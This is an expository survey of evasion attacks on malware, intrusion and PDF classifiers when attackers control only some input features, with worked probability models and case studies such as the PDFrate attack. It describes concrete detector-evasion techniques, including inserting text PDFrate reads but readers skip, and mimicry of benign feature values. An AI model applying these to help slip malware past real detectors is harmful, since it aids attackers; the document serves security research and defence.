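# Evasion attacks on classifiers when the attacker controls only some input features

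## What the attacker can set, what is fixed and what stays hidden

An evasion attack is a change to an input, made after training, that causes a classifier to mislabel it. Spammers reword messages to get past filters, and malware authors add harmless code to their programs to get past scanners. Much of the research deals with images, where the attacker can alter any pixel. Attackers rarely have that much control over the inputs to malware, fraud and network intrusion detectors. Some of the values these detectors use come from other people's machines or from records the attacker cannot change, and some are hidden from the attacker.

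In a network connection, a computer sends data to a remote server, the server replies, and a monitor records the exchange. The sender chooses how many bytes to send, and the server determines how many come back. The monitor adds its own statistics, such as the rate of connections over some period, and the sender never sees them. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) divides the record roughly this way to test intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic.

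Each number in the record is a feature, and the list x = (x1, …, xd) is the feature vector. A classifier assigns the vector a label, here "malicious" or "harmless". Most classifiers first compute a score s(x), which is higher for inputs that look more malicious, and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold t. The attacker starts with a connection for which s(x) ≥ t and looks for a changed version x′ that still does its harm but has s(x′) < t.

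### Dividing the feature vector

A controllable feature is one whose value the attacker can set, perhaps only within limits. A fixed feature is one the attacker cannot change, or cannot change without ruining the attack. An unknown feature is a fixed feature whose value the attacker also cannot see. The classifier's score depends on all the features, so the fixed ones raise or lower it whatever the attacker does. If the attacker can see the fixed values, they can choose the controllable ones to compensate. If some values are unknown, the attacker has to guess them or look for settings that would work across most of the values they might take.

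A feature can be fixed because the attacker cannot reach it or because changing it would break the attack. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) applies both criteria to network traffic. An attacker can pad or delay packets to change their lengths and the time between them without harming the attack, but the mean size of packets sent from server to client is extremely hard to influence.

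An attacker can often change a feature in only one direction. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) attack an Android malware detector by only adding code to malicious apps, because removing code might break the malicious function. They write such limits as a lower and an upper bound on the change in each feature, and the lower bound for an add-only feature is zero. The attacker can therefore use an add-only feature to make malware resemble a harmless app only if the harmless app has more of that feature.

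Other features change as a result of the attacker's actions, but the attacker cannot set them at will. Many of these indirectly controllable features are aggregates, such as connection rates. Li holds them constant during the attack. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) also bars the attacker from changing them directly, but allows an aggregate to be recomputed when a field it depends on has changed. The recomputed value is closer to what a real monitor would record.

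Deciding which features the attacker controls is partly a judgement. Li counts the sender's TCP flags (markers in the packet header that open, close or otherwise manage a connection) as controllable and the gaps between packets in a flow as indirect features. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) treats the gaps as controllable but not the flags. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) treats the delays between the attacker's own packets as controllable in two datasets, on the ground that senders schedule their packets regardless of what the server does. That argument is sound for the sender's own packets but weaker for gaps measured across the whole flow. Those gaps depend on both ends, so a study that treats them as controllable overstates the attacker's control.

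The defender also affects what share of the input the attacker can alter, by choosing how much the classifier reads. *NetGuise* (2026), a method for disguising traffic from a censor's classifier, alters only the first 30 packets of a connection. When the classifier read 100 packets instead of 30, the two reported evasion rates fell from 82.4 to 26.1 per cent and from 90.2 to 46.4 per cent. The sender could still alter the first 30 packets, but they made up a smaller part of what the classifier read.

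### Knowing the classifier, seeing the input, changing the input

Discussions of "strong" and "weak" attackers often conflate what the attacker knows about the classifier, what they can see of the input, and what they can change in it. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists attacker knowledge and attacker capabilities under separate headings. It is less common to separate knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the input, but the distinction matters whenever some features are hidden from the attacker.

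Knowledge of the classifier is the best studied of the three. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can compute which changes lower the score. An attacker without this knowledge may train their own classifier as a surrogate for the target, alter inputs until the surrogate mislabels them, and use those inputs against the target. Success on the target is called transfer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who sees only the labels that the target returns for chosen inputs and trains a surrogate on them. A neural network hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24 per cent of the resulting inputs. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the approach to other types of model. With 800 queries, the attack made a classifier hosted by Amazon mislabel 96.19 per cent of the altered inputs and one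 hosted by Google mislabel 88.94 per cent.

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) consider it unlikely that an intruder on a real network would have white-box knowledge, because the detector sits on one of the best-protected machines. The intruder also gets little feedback, since alerts go to an administrator and every query risks setting off some other alarm. The features are easier to guess because most such detectors use similar ones. The attacker that Apruzzese and colleagues find most realistic therefore alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data. Li's attacker also never queries the target, but is better informed because it knows the features and has labelled training data.

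Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, put knowledge and power into one scheme. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- Features: which features the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: which learning algorithm the attacker uses to build the attack, and so how close it comes to the target's.
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
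- Leverage: which features the attacker can modify.

Reading and writing come apart easily. One of their test cases is a system that predicts, from Twitter posts and public vulnerability databases, which software flaws criminals will exploit. An attacker can read a database entry but cannot change it. They can post tweets, though they cannot stop other people from posting, and a batch of tweets meant to shift the frequency of certain words also raises the tweet count. (The attack in that case targets the training data, but an evasion attack would face the same division.)

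Suciu and colleagues include two kinds of ignorance in the features dimension. An attacker may not know that the classifier uses a feature, or may know that it does but be unable to see the feature's value.

They also measured how much each limit reduces the success of an evasion attack, using a network that recognises handwritten digits and 100 attempts per setting. With full knowledge and every pixel open to change, 80 per cent of attempts succeeded. The rate was still 80 per cent when 62 per cent of the pixels were modifiable, but it fell to 34 per cent when 41 per cent were modifiable and to 4 per cent when 18 per cent were. The low figures probably overstate how much the limit protects the classifier, because the experimenters planned each attack as if every pixel could be changed, then discarded any changes to the border pixels that were off limits. An attacker who knew the limit would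 have planned the attack using only the modifiable pixels.

Hiding features reduced the attack's success far more. The attacker trained a surrogate on images with a frame of 3 or 6 pixels cropped away. The attack succeeded on the surrogate in 67 and 86 per cent of attempts in the two settings, but on the real classifier, which received the whole image, it succeeded in only 3 and 7 per cent. Cropping a 3-pixel frame from a digit image of the usual 28 by 28 pixels leaves about 62 per cent of it, the same share that was enough for an 80 per cent success rate when the attacker could see everything. However, training on cropped images also gives the attacker a poor copy of the classifier, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of the unseen values.

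Comparing success rates across studies also requires care because the denominators differ. Suciu and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, while Li divides them by only the inputs that the target had labelled correctly before the attack.

### Mimicry

The obvious attack is to give the controllable features the values that harmless inputs have. This is called mimicry, a name that comes from work on detectors that monitor the programs running on a single computer. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied a detector called pH, which monitors a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system). During normal use, pH learns which short runs of calls occur (six in a row in the version tested). Later, it treats any new run as a sign of attack.

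An intruder who has taken over a program must make certain system calls in a fixed order but can insert others between them. Nearly any call can serve as padding, because a call with an invalid argument fails without doing anything, yet the detector still records it as an ordinary call. Wagner and Soto compare the set of call sequences the detector accepts with the set that achieves the intruder's aim. Mimicry, in which the intruder achieves that aim with a sequence the detector accepts, is possible exactly when the two sets overlap, and a program can check this in under a second.

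The researchers' first attempt found no version of the attack that the detector would accept. Three of the original calls could not be reached through any run the detector had learned, and padding could not hide them. The researchers dropped those calls and changed the attack to do a different kind of harm. The search then produced a sequence of 135 calls, eight of which belonged to the attack, and a check against the learned database gave no mismatches. They did not build a working exploit from the sequence. They also assumed that the intruder knew how the detector worked and had a good approximation of its database.

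### Feature space and problem space

Classifiers take vectors as input, but attackers send files, packets and applications. Feature space is the set of possible vectors, and problem space is the set of real objects from which software computes them. Apruzzese and colleagues give the duration of a connection as an example. A feature-space attack raises that one number, while a problem-space attack requires someone to rewrite the malware to pause between messages so that the monitor records a longer connection. To edit the number itself, an intruder would have to take over the component that extracts the features, and would then have little need for evasion.

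Turning a feature vector back into a real object is often hard. There may be no program with exactly the desired features, and adding one element to a program tends to bring in others. A new function call, for example, needs valid parameters and imported code. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features, and these can raise or lower the classifier's score. They also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same constraints. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every vector that the constraints permit, which is true for images but seldom for software.

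A feature-space test in which no attack succeeds is therefore reassuring for the defender if its constraints match the real ones, but they often don't. Li acknowledges that his altered vectors may contain fractional packet counts or contradictory values (total bytes against mean packet size, for instance), and that nobody checked whether the attacks would still work. He also holds fixed aggregates that a real sender would change. His vectors include some that no connection could produce and omit some that a connection could, so his success rates are neither an upper nor a lower bound on those on a real network. The problem is common in this field. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticizes existing attacks for concentrating on getting past the model and neglecting whether the traffic remains malicious.

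### Which features, how many and how far

Research on images usually limits how far an attacker may move the input, so that a person would not notice the change. Other work limits how many features may change. Partial control is a limit on which ones. Li's constraint combines the limits on which and how far. With every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an altered vector x′ is admissible if

|x′i − xi| ≤ ε for every controllable feature i, and x′i = xi for every other feature.

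The network determines which features the attacker can control, while the experimenter chooses ε. A larger ε allows larger changes to those features, but no value of ε lets the attacker change what the server returns.

The number of features an attacker controls is little help in judging whether they can evade a classifier unless we also know which features it relies on. Suppose a detector reads 41 features but relies almost entirely on one, the number of bytes the server sends back. An attacker who can choose any one feature to change will evade the detector by changing that one, but an attacker who controls only the other 40 will fail, however much they change them.

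Distance limits also suit traffic and software poorly. A person would not notice an altered byte count, so an attacker often has no reason to keep the change small, and Pierazzi and colleagues find such limits less relevant for problem-space attacks. A distance limit can also include changes the attacker cannot make. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* points out that the mean and spread of the delays between packets are statistically linked. A sender therefore cannot reach every combination of the two within a given distance of the original.

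## How the chance of evasion depends on the features controlled: a worked model

An attacker who controls more features has a better chance of evading a classifier, but the chance does not rise by the same amount with each additional feature. An invented example shows why. A detector scores 20 independent features and flags an input when the total exceeds 0. In a malicious input, each feature the attacker doesn't control adds a normally distributed score with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 1. Each controlled feature adds −1, because the attacker sets it to its most harmless-looking value.

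With no features controlled, the total averages 20 × 0.4 = 8. Each controlled feature lowers that average by 1.4 and removes one source of random variation. With k features controlled, the average is 8 − 1.4k and the standard deviation is √(20 − k), so the chance that the total does not exceed 0 is

P(evasion) = Φ((1.4k − 8) / √(20 − k)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

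| Features controlled (k) | Average total | Standard deviation | Chance of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 4.47 | 4% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.24 | 11% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 4.00 | 27% |
| 6 | −0.4 | 3.74 | 54% |
| 8 | −3.2 | 3.46 | 82% |
| 10 | −6.0 | 3.16 | 97% |

The chance of evasion follows an S-shaped curve as k increases. The possible totals form a bell curve, and the attacker succeeds when the total is at or below 0. Each controlled feature shifts the bell curve to the left. The first moves only part of the thin tail past 0, so it raises the chance of evasion by less than 3 percentage points. The sixth and seventh each raise it by more than 14 points because they move the thick middle past 0. By the tenth, little of the bell curve remains above 0.

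The bell curve also narrows, because features the attacker has set no longer vary. This lowers the chance of evasion while the average total is above 0 and raises it once the average is below 0. If the standard deviation stayed at 4.47, the chance would be 30 per cent instead of 27 with four features controlled, and 76 per cent instead of 82 with eight.

The 4 per cent at k = 0 are malicious inputs that the detector misses without any attack. If we count only inputs that the detector flagged beforehand, as Li does, the chance of evasion with four controlled features falls from 27 to 25 per cent. The defender can reduce evasion by lowering the threshold. With a threshold of −3, an attacker who controls six features has a 24 per cent chance of evasion instead of 54, but the detector raises more false alarms.

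All 20 features matter equally in this model, which is unusual. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) considers linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The more evenly the weights are spread, the more features an attacker has to change. Suppose that control of any one of four features lowered the average total by 3.5, and control of any one of the other 16 lowered it by 0.875. The 20 reductions would still add up to 28. An attacker would need to control three of the four stronger features to bring the average below 0, or ten features if limited to the weaker ones. The curve that researchers measured on network data, in the section on NSL-KDD, may therefore have a different shape from this one.

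### Unknown features in an additive detector

The detector in the example is additive, meaning that its score is a sum with one term for each feature:

s(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd).

Setting a controllable feature changes only that feature's term in the score. The attacker therefore gets the lowest possible score by choosing, for each controllable feature separately, the allowed value with the smallest term. The other features do not affect this choice, so the best attack is the same whether or not the attacker can see them, although an attacker who cannot see them will be unsure whether the attack will work.

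With six features controlled, the attack succeeds if the 14 fixed features add up to 6 or less. An attacker who sees none of the fixed features has a 54 per cent chance of success, while one who sees all 14 knows the outcome before sending anything. If the attacker sees seven, the chance is 89 per cent when those seven add up to 0 and 25 per cent when they add up to 5. An attacker with many malicious inputs can therefore use the fixed features they see to choose which inputs to send, although seeing those features does not change how they alter each input.

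This requires the attacker to set each feature without changing the others, which is often impossible because of the side-effect features that Pierazzi and colleagues describe. The changes needed also vary between inputs, since some inputs already have harmless-looking values. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware, notes that when feature values are bounded, the set of features to change generally differs from one malicious sample to the next.

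### Features that depend on one another

An additive detector cannot take into account that two values, each common on its own, almost never occur together. A better detector would use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the whole input under attack divided by its probability among harmless inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a detector that flags the inputs with the highest ratios catches at least as many attacks as any other detector with the same false-alarm rate.

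Let K be the fixed features that the attacker can see, U the unknown features and C the controllable ones. Let p_ben be the distribution of benign inputs and p_mal the distribution of malicious inputs before any alteration. A careful attacker mimics benign inputs by observing K and drawing C from p_ben(C|K), the distribution of C among benign inputs with the same K. The draw cannot depend on U, because the attacker does not see it.

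The altered inputs therefore occur with probability p_mal(K,U) × p_ben(C|K). Harmless inputs occur with probability p_ben(K,U) × p_ben(C|K,U). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio left to the detector:

[p_mal(K,U) / p_ben(K,U)] × [p_ben(C|K) / p_ben(C|K,U)].

If there are no unknown features, the fraction involving C equals 1 and the ratio is p_mal(K)/p_ben(K), so only the fixed features help the detector distinguish malicious inputs from harmless ones. Suppose the only fixed feature is a yes-or-no value, which is "yes" for 60 per cent of malicious inputs and 10 per cent of harmless ones. The best detector flags every "yes", so it misses 40 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless inputs. Its average error is 25 per cent if the two kinds of input are equally common.

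No attack on the controllable features can push the best detector's error above 25 per cent, because a detector can always ignore those features. Perfect mimicry is therefore the strongest attack against a detector designed to withstand it. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove a more general result. If an attacker can move a malicious input and a harmless one to the same point, no classifier can label both correctly, and the smallest achievable error depends on how much of the two distributions an attacker can pair off in this way. When the attacker can set C freely and nothing else, two inputs pair off exactly when their fixed features agree, which gives 25 per cent again. (Their adversary may alter harmless inputs too, but that does not change the figure here.)

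The mimic has to take K into account. An attacker who ignored K when copying C from harmless inputs would produce combinations of C and K that are rare among harmless inputs. The detector could use those mismatches, just as it could if K were hidden from the attacker.

With unknown features, mismatches between C and U can give the attack away. The fraction p_ben(C|K)/p_ben(C|K,U) is large when a value of C looks ordinary given what the attacker sees but is rare given what the detector also sees. For a harmless input the fraction is usually below 1, which counts in the input's favour. The average strength of that evidence over harmless inputs is the conditional mutual information

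I(C;U|K) = E_ben[ log( p_ben(C|K,U) / p_ben(C|K) ) ],

which measures how much U tells us about C once we know K. If it is zero, C and U are unrelated given K, and the attacker's ignorance of U creates no mismatches for the detector to find. If it is large, the detector has a good deal to work with, provided it has learned how C and U go together. An additive detector gains nothing from it.

### Guessing a hidden value

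As another invented example, suppose the attacker must fill in a field C, which the detector compares with a record U that the attacker cannot see. In harmless inputs, C always equals U. U has four possible values, which occur in 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of both harmless inputs and the attacker's inputs. Nothing the attacker can see helps them guess U.

In a single attempt, an attacker who enters the most common value has a 70 per cent chance of matching U. An attacker who enters each value as often as harmless users do has only a 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52 per cent chance.

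Cryptographers have studied a similar problem, in which a forger must produce a message that fits a secret key. *Artificial-Noise-Aided Message Authentication Codes with Information-Theoretic Security* (2015) uses a formulation by Maurer in which the receiver, who knows the key, tests whether a message came from the legitimate sender or from a forger. By a bound due to Simmons, the forger's best chance of success is at least 2^(−I), where I is the mutual information, in bits, between the message and the secret rule for encoding it. *Strengthening Simmon's bound on impersonation* (1991) states and improves this bound.

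In the example, I is 1.36 bits and the bound is 39 per cent, well below the 70 per cent that the attacker can achieve. With four equally common values, I would be 2 bits, and both the bound and the attacker's best chance would be 25 per cent. A hidden feature therefore protects best when its values are equally common and the controllable features depend closely on it. *Authentication over Noisy Channels* (2008) makes a similar point about messages, which must carry enough information about the key to convince the receiver that they are genuine.

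An attacker who always guesses the most common value becomes conspicuous over many attempts. Ten harmless inputs in a row would all have that value only 2.8 per cent of the time, and 20 in a row only 0.08 per cent. A defender who can link the attempts will notice the run, even if the detector blocks every mismatch, because every attempt that gets through has the same value. Sampling values in the same proportions as harmless inputs only partly hides the pattern, because 94 per cent of the sampled values that match are the most common one, compared with 70 per cent in harmless inputs.

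*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) describes an attacker who wants both reward and stealth. At equilibrium, this attacker chooses only among the most rewarding options, in the same proportions as they occur in normal behaviour. In the example, an attacker who used only the most common value and one other, in their usual ratio of seven to one, would match 62.5 per cent of the time.

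Suppose the detector fixes its false-alarm rate and pools n independent attempts by the same attacker. By Stein's lemma, its chance of missing the attack falls roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the relative entropy between harmless and attacked inputs, a measure of how easily a test can tell them apart. According to *On the Exponential Approximation of Type II Error Probability of Distributed Test* (2019), the approximation works without a large number of samples. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) similarly uses relative entropy to measure how well a message hidden inside an innocent-looking one escapes detection.

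For the mimic who draws C from p_ben(C|K), D is the relative entropy of the fixed features plus I(C;U|K). In the matching example, the fixed features contribute nothing and I(C;U|K) is 0.94 nats, so over a long series each further attempt by the mimic multiplies the chance of a miss by about 0.39. If the detector looked only for mismatches, the factor would be 0.52. The rest of the evidence comes from the most common value, which appears among the matches more often than it does in benign inputs.

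These calculations assume that one detector sees both C and U. In joint credit scoring, covered in a later section, different organisations hold different features, and the attacker cannot see the other party's. If the organisations can exchange only limited information, they have to look for mismatches without pooling all their data. Wu and Watanabe (2026), in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence*, note that exact formulas for how fast errors fall in such tests had existed only for testing against independence and against conditional independence. An attacker who chooses C without seeing U creates a problem of testing against conditional independence, because C and U are then independent given K. Wu and Watanabe add a formula for the reverse test, in which independence is the normal state and dependence is what must be detected.

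### Flash malware and features that an attacker can match

If an attacker can give malware exactly the feature values of harmless files, the likelihood ratio is 1 and no classifier can tell the two apart. Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues make this argument in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017), about a file format once common for web animations and games. They call features that an attacker can match in this way "intrinsically weak". They also distinguish this kind of evasion, mimicry, from blind-spot evasion, where the altered malware has feature values for which the classifier saw little or no training data and so had no good basis for a label. Retraining on altered examples should fix blind spots, but it cannot separate files whose features are the same.

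They express this as a split of the extra error that an attack causes. Let f* be the best classifier for unaltered data and f′ the best classifier for the attacked data. Let E be the error rate before the attack and E_a the error rate under it. Then

E_a(f*) − E(f*) = [E_a(f′) − E(f*)] + [E_a(f*) − E_a(f′)].

The bracket containing E(f*) is the feature vulnerability, the increase in error that remains after ideal retraining. The other bracket is the learning vulnerability, which retraining can remove. For example, if an attack raised the error from 2 to 50 per cent and ideal retraining lowered it to 12, the feature vulnerability would be 10 percentage points and the learning vulnerability 38.

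To test the idea, Maiorca and colleagues built a detector called FlashBuster, which counts a Flash file's structural elements, such as frames and images, and its uses of Flash's built-in functions. They capped each count at 10, kept 50 features, and used 2,209 malicious and 4,426 harmless files, half for training and half for testing. The simulated attacker could only add content, as in the Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. The attack changed feature vectors rather than files, although the researchers also made a few working files by hand.

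At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the support vector machines (classifiers that draw a boundary between the two classes) missed every attack after 100 additions. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught 40 per cent. The researchers warn against reading this as a strength of random forests, because they designed the attacks against a support vector machine as a surrogate, and the attacks may have transferred badly to the forest.

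They then added 3,000 altered samples to each training set, made by applying 50, 100 and 150 changes to each of 1,000 malicious files. The retrained classifiers were only slightly more robust to attack. Their explanation is that none of the features is much more frequent in malware than in harmless files, so an attacker who can only add content can raise the counts until they match those in harmless files.

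As evidence, they used the Bhattacharyya coefficient to estimate how much the altered malware overlapped with harmless files. The coefficient runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions, and half of it is an upper limit on the best possible classifier's error. After 100 changes, that limit rose by 0.076 when the attack targeted the original classifier and by 0.131 when it targeted the retrained one. Retraining seems to have led the attacker to imitate harmless files more closely.

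However, a complete match would bring the limit to 0.5, and a rise of 0.131 does not show that the attack achieved one. The estimate also assumes that both kinds of file are normally distributed with the same spread in every feature, which describes capped counts poorly. Maiorca and colleagues also say that the altered files remain "considerably different" from harmless ones, to explain why adding them to the training data did little harm to ordinary detection. Retraining cannot separate identical files, but the experiment does not show that these files had become identical.

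### Exploiting the classifier's errors

The likelihood-ratio calculation assumes that the detector uses the true distributions of harmless and attacked inputs. Real classifiers estimate these from limited data, and an attacker can exploit their errors without mimicking harmless inputs. The attack in the 20-feature example may do this. It sets ten features to their most harmless-looking values, and perhaps no harmless input has that combination, but the additive detector passes it because the total is low. Real attacks can therefore succeed more often than perfect mimicry would against an ideal detector.

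Retraining is more useful against such attacks. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) ran eight automated attacks on 200 samples of Windows malware that each detector had correctly identified. With a standard set of several thousand features, three tree-based detectors withstood every attack on between 73.5 and 81 per cent of the samples. Training on altered examples raised this to about 95 per cent, with no loss in ordinary detection. Changing the features also helped a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a file by its resemblance to known examples. It was evaded on every sample with the standard features, but withstood every attack on 93.5 per cent of samples with 40 features that the researchers had picked because they are hard to change.

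The variety of the training examples also affects the result. *REPLICANT* (2026) hardened Android malware detectors by training them on attacks from a learned attacker, and the detectors also became robust to an attack not used in training. Examples from a greedy, deterministic attack were less varied because it kept reusing a small set of changes. Maiorca and colleagues retrained on examples from a single gradient-based method, so a lack of variety may account for part of their small improvement. The retraining still helped with ordinary new malware. On files that first appeared in 2016, after the training period, it raised one support vector machine's accuracy from 69.5 to 85.1 per cent.

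To draw C from p_ben(C|K), the attacker also needs enough harmless examples with the same K, which may be scarce when K is unusual, as it often is in malicious inputs. If they copy C from examples whose K is only loosely similar, they leave mismatches between C and K that a good detector can find, even when no features are hidden.

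## PDFrate: mimicry with a third of the features

An attacker can exploit a classifier's errors and mimic harmless inputs at the same time. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) put both aims into one formula and tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files. In 2014, two of the eight researchers attacked PDFrate, a detector that anyone could use online, although they could set only a third of its features.

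### The mimicry term

The attacker starts with a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for the altered sample x that minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xi)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here g is the score of the classifier or of a surrogate, and a sample counts as malicious when its score is 0 or more. The sum runs over n harmless samples xi that the attacker has collected. k is largest when x equals xi and shrinks as the two move apart, at a rate set by h, so the sum is large where harmless samples are common. λ weights this mimicry term against the score, and d_max limits how far x may move from x⁰.

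A score just below 0 would evade the classifier, but a defender could catch such a sample by lowering the threshold slightly, so the attacker tries to get the score as low as possible. They use gradient descent, taking small steps in the direction that lowers F fastest and returning to the edge of the permitted region if a step leads outside it.

With λ = 0, the attacker only tries to lower the classifier's score. This can fail in regions where the scores are more or less arbitrary. The descent may stop where the score is flat and the label is still "malicious", or reach a point where the surrogate's score is low but the target's is not. A larger λ steers the attack towards harmless samples, where low scores are more dependable. This route is less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

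For PDF files, Biggio and colleagues set λ to 500 and h to 10, and used at most the 50 nearest harmless files. With 50 files, each one lowers F by 10 if the altered file matches it exactly, by 3.7 if the two differ by ten keywords, and by only 0.07 if they differ by 50, so distant files have almost no influence.

The features were counts of keywords that mark objects, such as pages and scripts, in a PDF file. An attacker can easily add objects by appending a new version of the document, but removing one may corrupt the file. Biggio and colleagues therefore allowed the counts only to increase, and d_max was the number of keywords the attacker could add. They used 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 harmless files from the web, half for training and half for testing. They set each detector's threshold to allow false alarms on 0.5 per cent of harmless files.

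Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine (SVM). Because a linear score is additive, the attack was the same for every file. It added the keyword that counted most strongly towards "harmless", up to a cap of 100, then moved on to the next. An attacker limited to a surrogate trained on 100 samples did only slightly worse than one with white-box knowledge.

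Neural networks seemed much more robust when λ was 0 because of a weakness in the attack. Their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary between the classes, so for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps. With the mimicry term, the attack succeeded far more often against the neural networks and against some SVMs with curved boundaries. The term only slowed the attacker down against linear SVMs, which the simpler attack already evaded.

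These attacks changed keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to produce a PDF file with the desired counts, but the attack on PDFrate showed that this is harder when a detector uses many related features.

### Changing what PDFrate counted

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked PDFrate without access to its trained model. PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". It uses 202 features, including the file's size, the number of pages and fonts, the length of the author's name and the positions of certain keywords. Its developers had described 135 of these in a technical report. Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own code to compute those 135, using the report and the information PDFrate returned about test files.

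They found a way to set 35 features freely and to increase another 33. Most of the 35 are counts of different kinds of characters in fields such as the title and author. The other 33 are the file size and counts of elements such as pages, fonts and images. That left 67 features that the attacker could read but not change, and 67 that PDFrate's developers had not disclosed.

The method relied on a difference in how PDFrate and PDF readers process a file. A PDF reader starts at the end of the file, where a trailer gives the location of a table of the document's objects, and jumps to that table. PDFrate searches the raw bytes from beginning to end for certain text patterns. It therefore reads any text inserted between the table and the trailer, while PDF readers skip it. Inserting the word "obj" there twice, for example, raises a count of five objects to seven. Adding a three-letter author field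 can cut the recorded length of the author's name from ten to three, because PDFrate tends to use the last author field in the file.

The malicious code still works because PDF readers ignore the inserted text. Šrndić and Laskov checked every file before and after the change with Wepawet, an online malware analyser, and found the exploits intact. They concede that a defender who knew what to look for could easily detect the insertion.

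### Intended and achieved values

The attack algorithms worked in feature space, and Šrndić and Laskov then had to make a file with the values the algorithm had chosen. They could not do this exactly because PDFrate's features depend on one another. A longer author's name makes the file larger, which in turn changes the relative position of keywords elsewhere in it. They give the values for one file:

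| Feature | Original file | Intended | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 14 | 922 | 922 |
| Markers that end an object | 11 | 918 | 465 |
| Pages | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Length of author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Images in total | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| File size | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Relative position of first form keyword | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

Some of the intended values were impossible, such as a negative file size. Others contradicted each other, such as an author's name of length 0 with two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The file ended up with an 11-character name. The JavaScript count stayed at 3 because the attacker could only increase it. The relative position of the form keyword, an indirectly controllable feature, fell to about a tenth because the file grew to about ten times its original size.

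Šrndić and Laskov set the features one by one, without trying to work out these dependencies in advance, and relied on the result being close enough. Across all the attacks, about as many features changed as a side effect as on purpose, so the attacks altered well over the 68 features the attacker could set.

### Four levels of knowledge and two attacks

Šrndić and Laskov classify attackers by whether they know much or little about the feature set (F), the training data (T) and the classification algorithm (C), which gives eight scenarios. "FT", for example, means good knowledge of the features and training data but not of the algorithm. Šrndić and Laskov tested the four scenarios that include F, because they knew of no technique for an attacker without knowledge of the features.

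PDFrate's training data came from the public Contagio collection, so an attacker could obtain the same files. In the scenarios without T, the attacker used a substitute collection of the same size, with malicious files from the scanning service VirusTotal and harmless ones from web searches. In the scenarios without C, the attacker used an SVM in place of PDFrate's random forest.

In the mimicry attack, the attacker picks 30 harmless files at random and copies each one's values into all the controllable features of a separate copy of the malicious file. They score the 30 results on their own classifier and submit only the best one to PDFrate. The careful mimic in the previous section would instead look for harmless files with the same fixed features as the malicious file. Trying 30 files probably makes up for some of the disadvantage of choosing at random, since a few are likely to suit the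 malicious file better than others.

The other attack applies the formula of Biggio and colleagues, including the mimicry term, to a surrogate SVM. It needs a score that changes smoothly with the features, which a random forest does not provide, so this attack was possible only in scenarios F and FT. In both attacks, the attacker worked offline and sent PDFrate only the finished file.

Šrndić and Laskov used 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training set, which should be harder to disguise than files it had never processed. Before the attack, all but three scored 100 per cent. PDFrate's developers, Smutz and Stavrou, later repeated the attacks, and *When a Tree Falls* (2017) counts how many of the 100 files fell into each range of scores. The medians below are Šrndić and Laskov's, and the counts are from the repeat.

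| Attacker knows | Attack | Median score | Files below 50% | Files at 25% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Mimicry | 42% | 72 | 2 |
| F | Surrogate SVM | 33–34% | 99 | 7 |
| FC | Mimicry | 37% | 85 | 7 |
| FT | Mimicry | between 28% and 42% | 74 | 10 |
| FT | Surrogate SVM | 29% | 99 | 4 |
| FTC | Mimicry | 28% | 95 | 33 |

With a threshold of 50 per cent, an attacker who knew only the features could use the surrogate attack to evade PDFrate with 99 of the 100 files. Further knowledge could hardly improve on that, but it raised the mimicry attack's total from 72 files to 95. Which attack is better depends on the threshold. The surrogate attack brought nearly every file's score to between 25 and 50 per cent, while mimicry with full knowledge left five files at 50 or above but brought a third of the files down to 25 or less.

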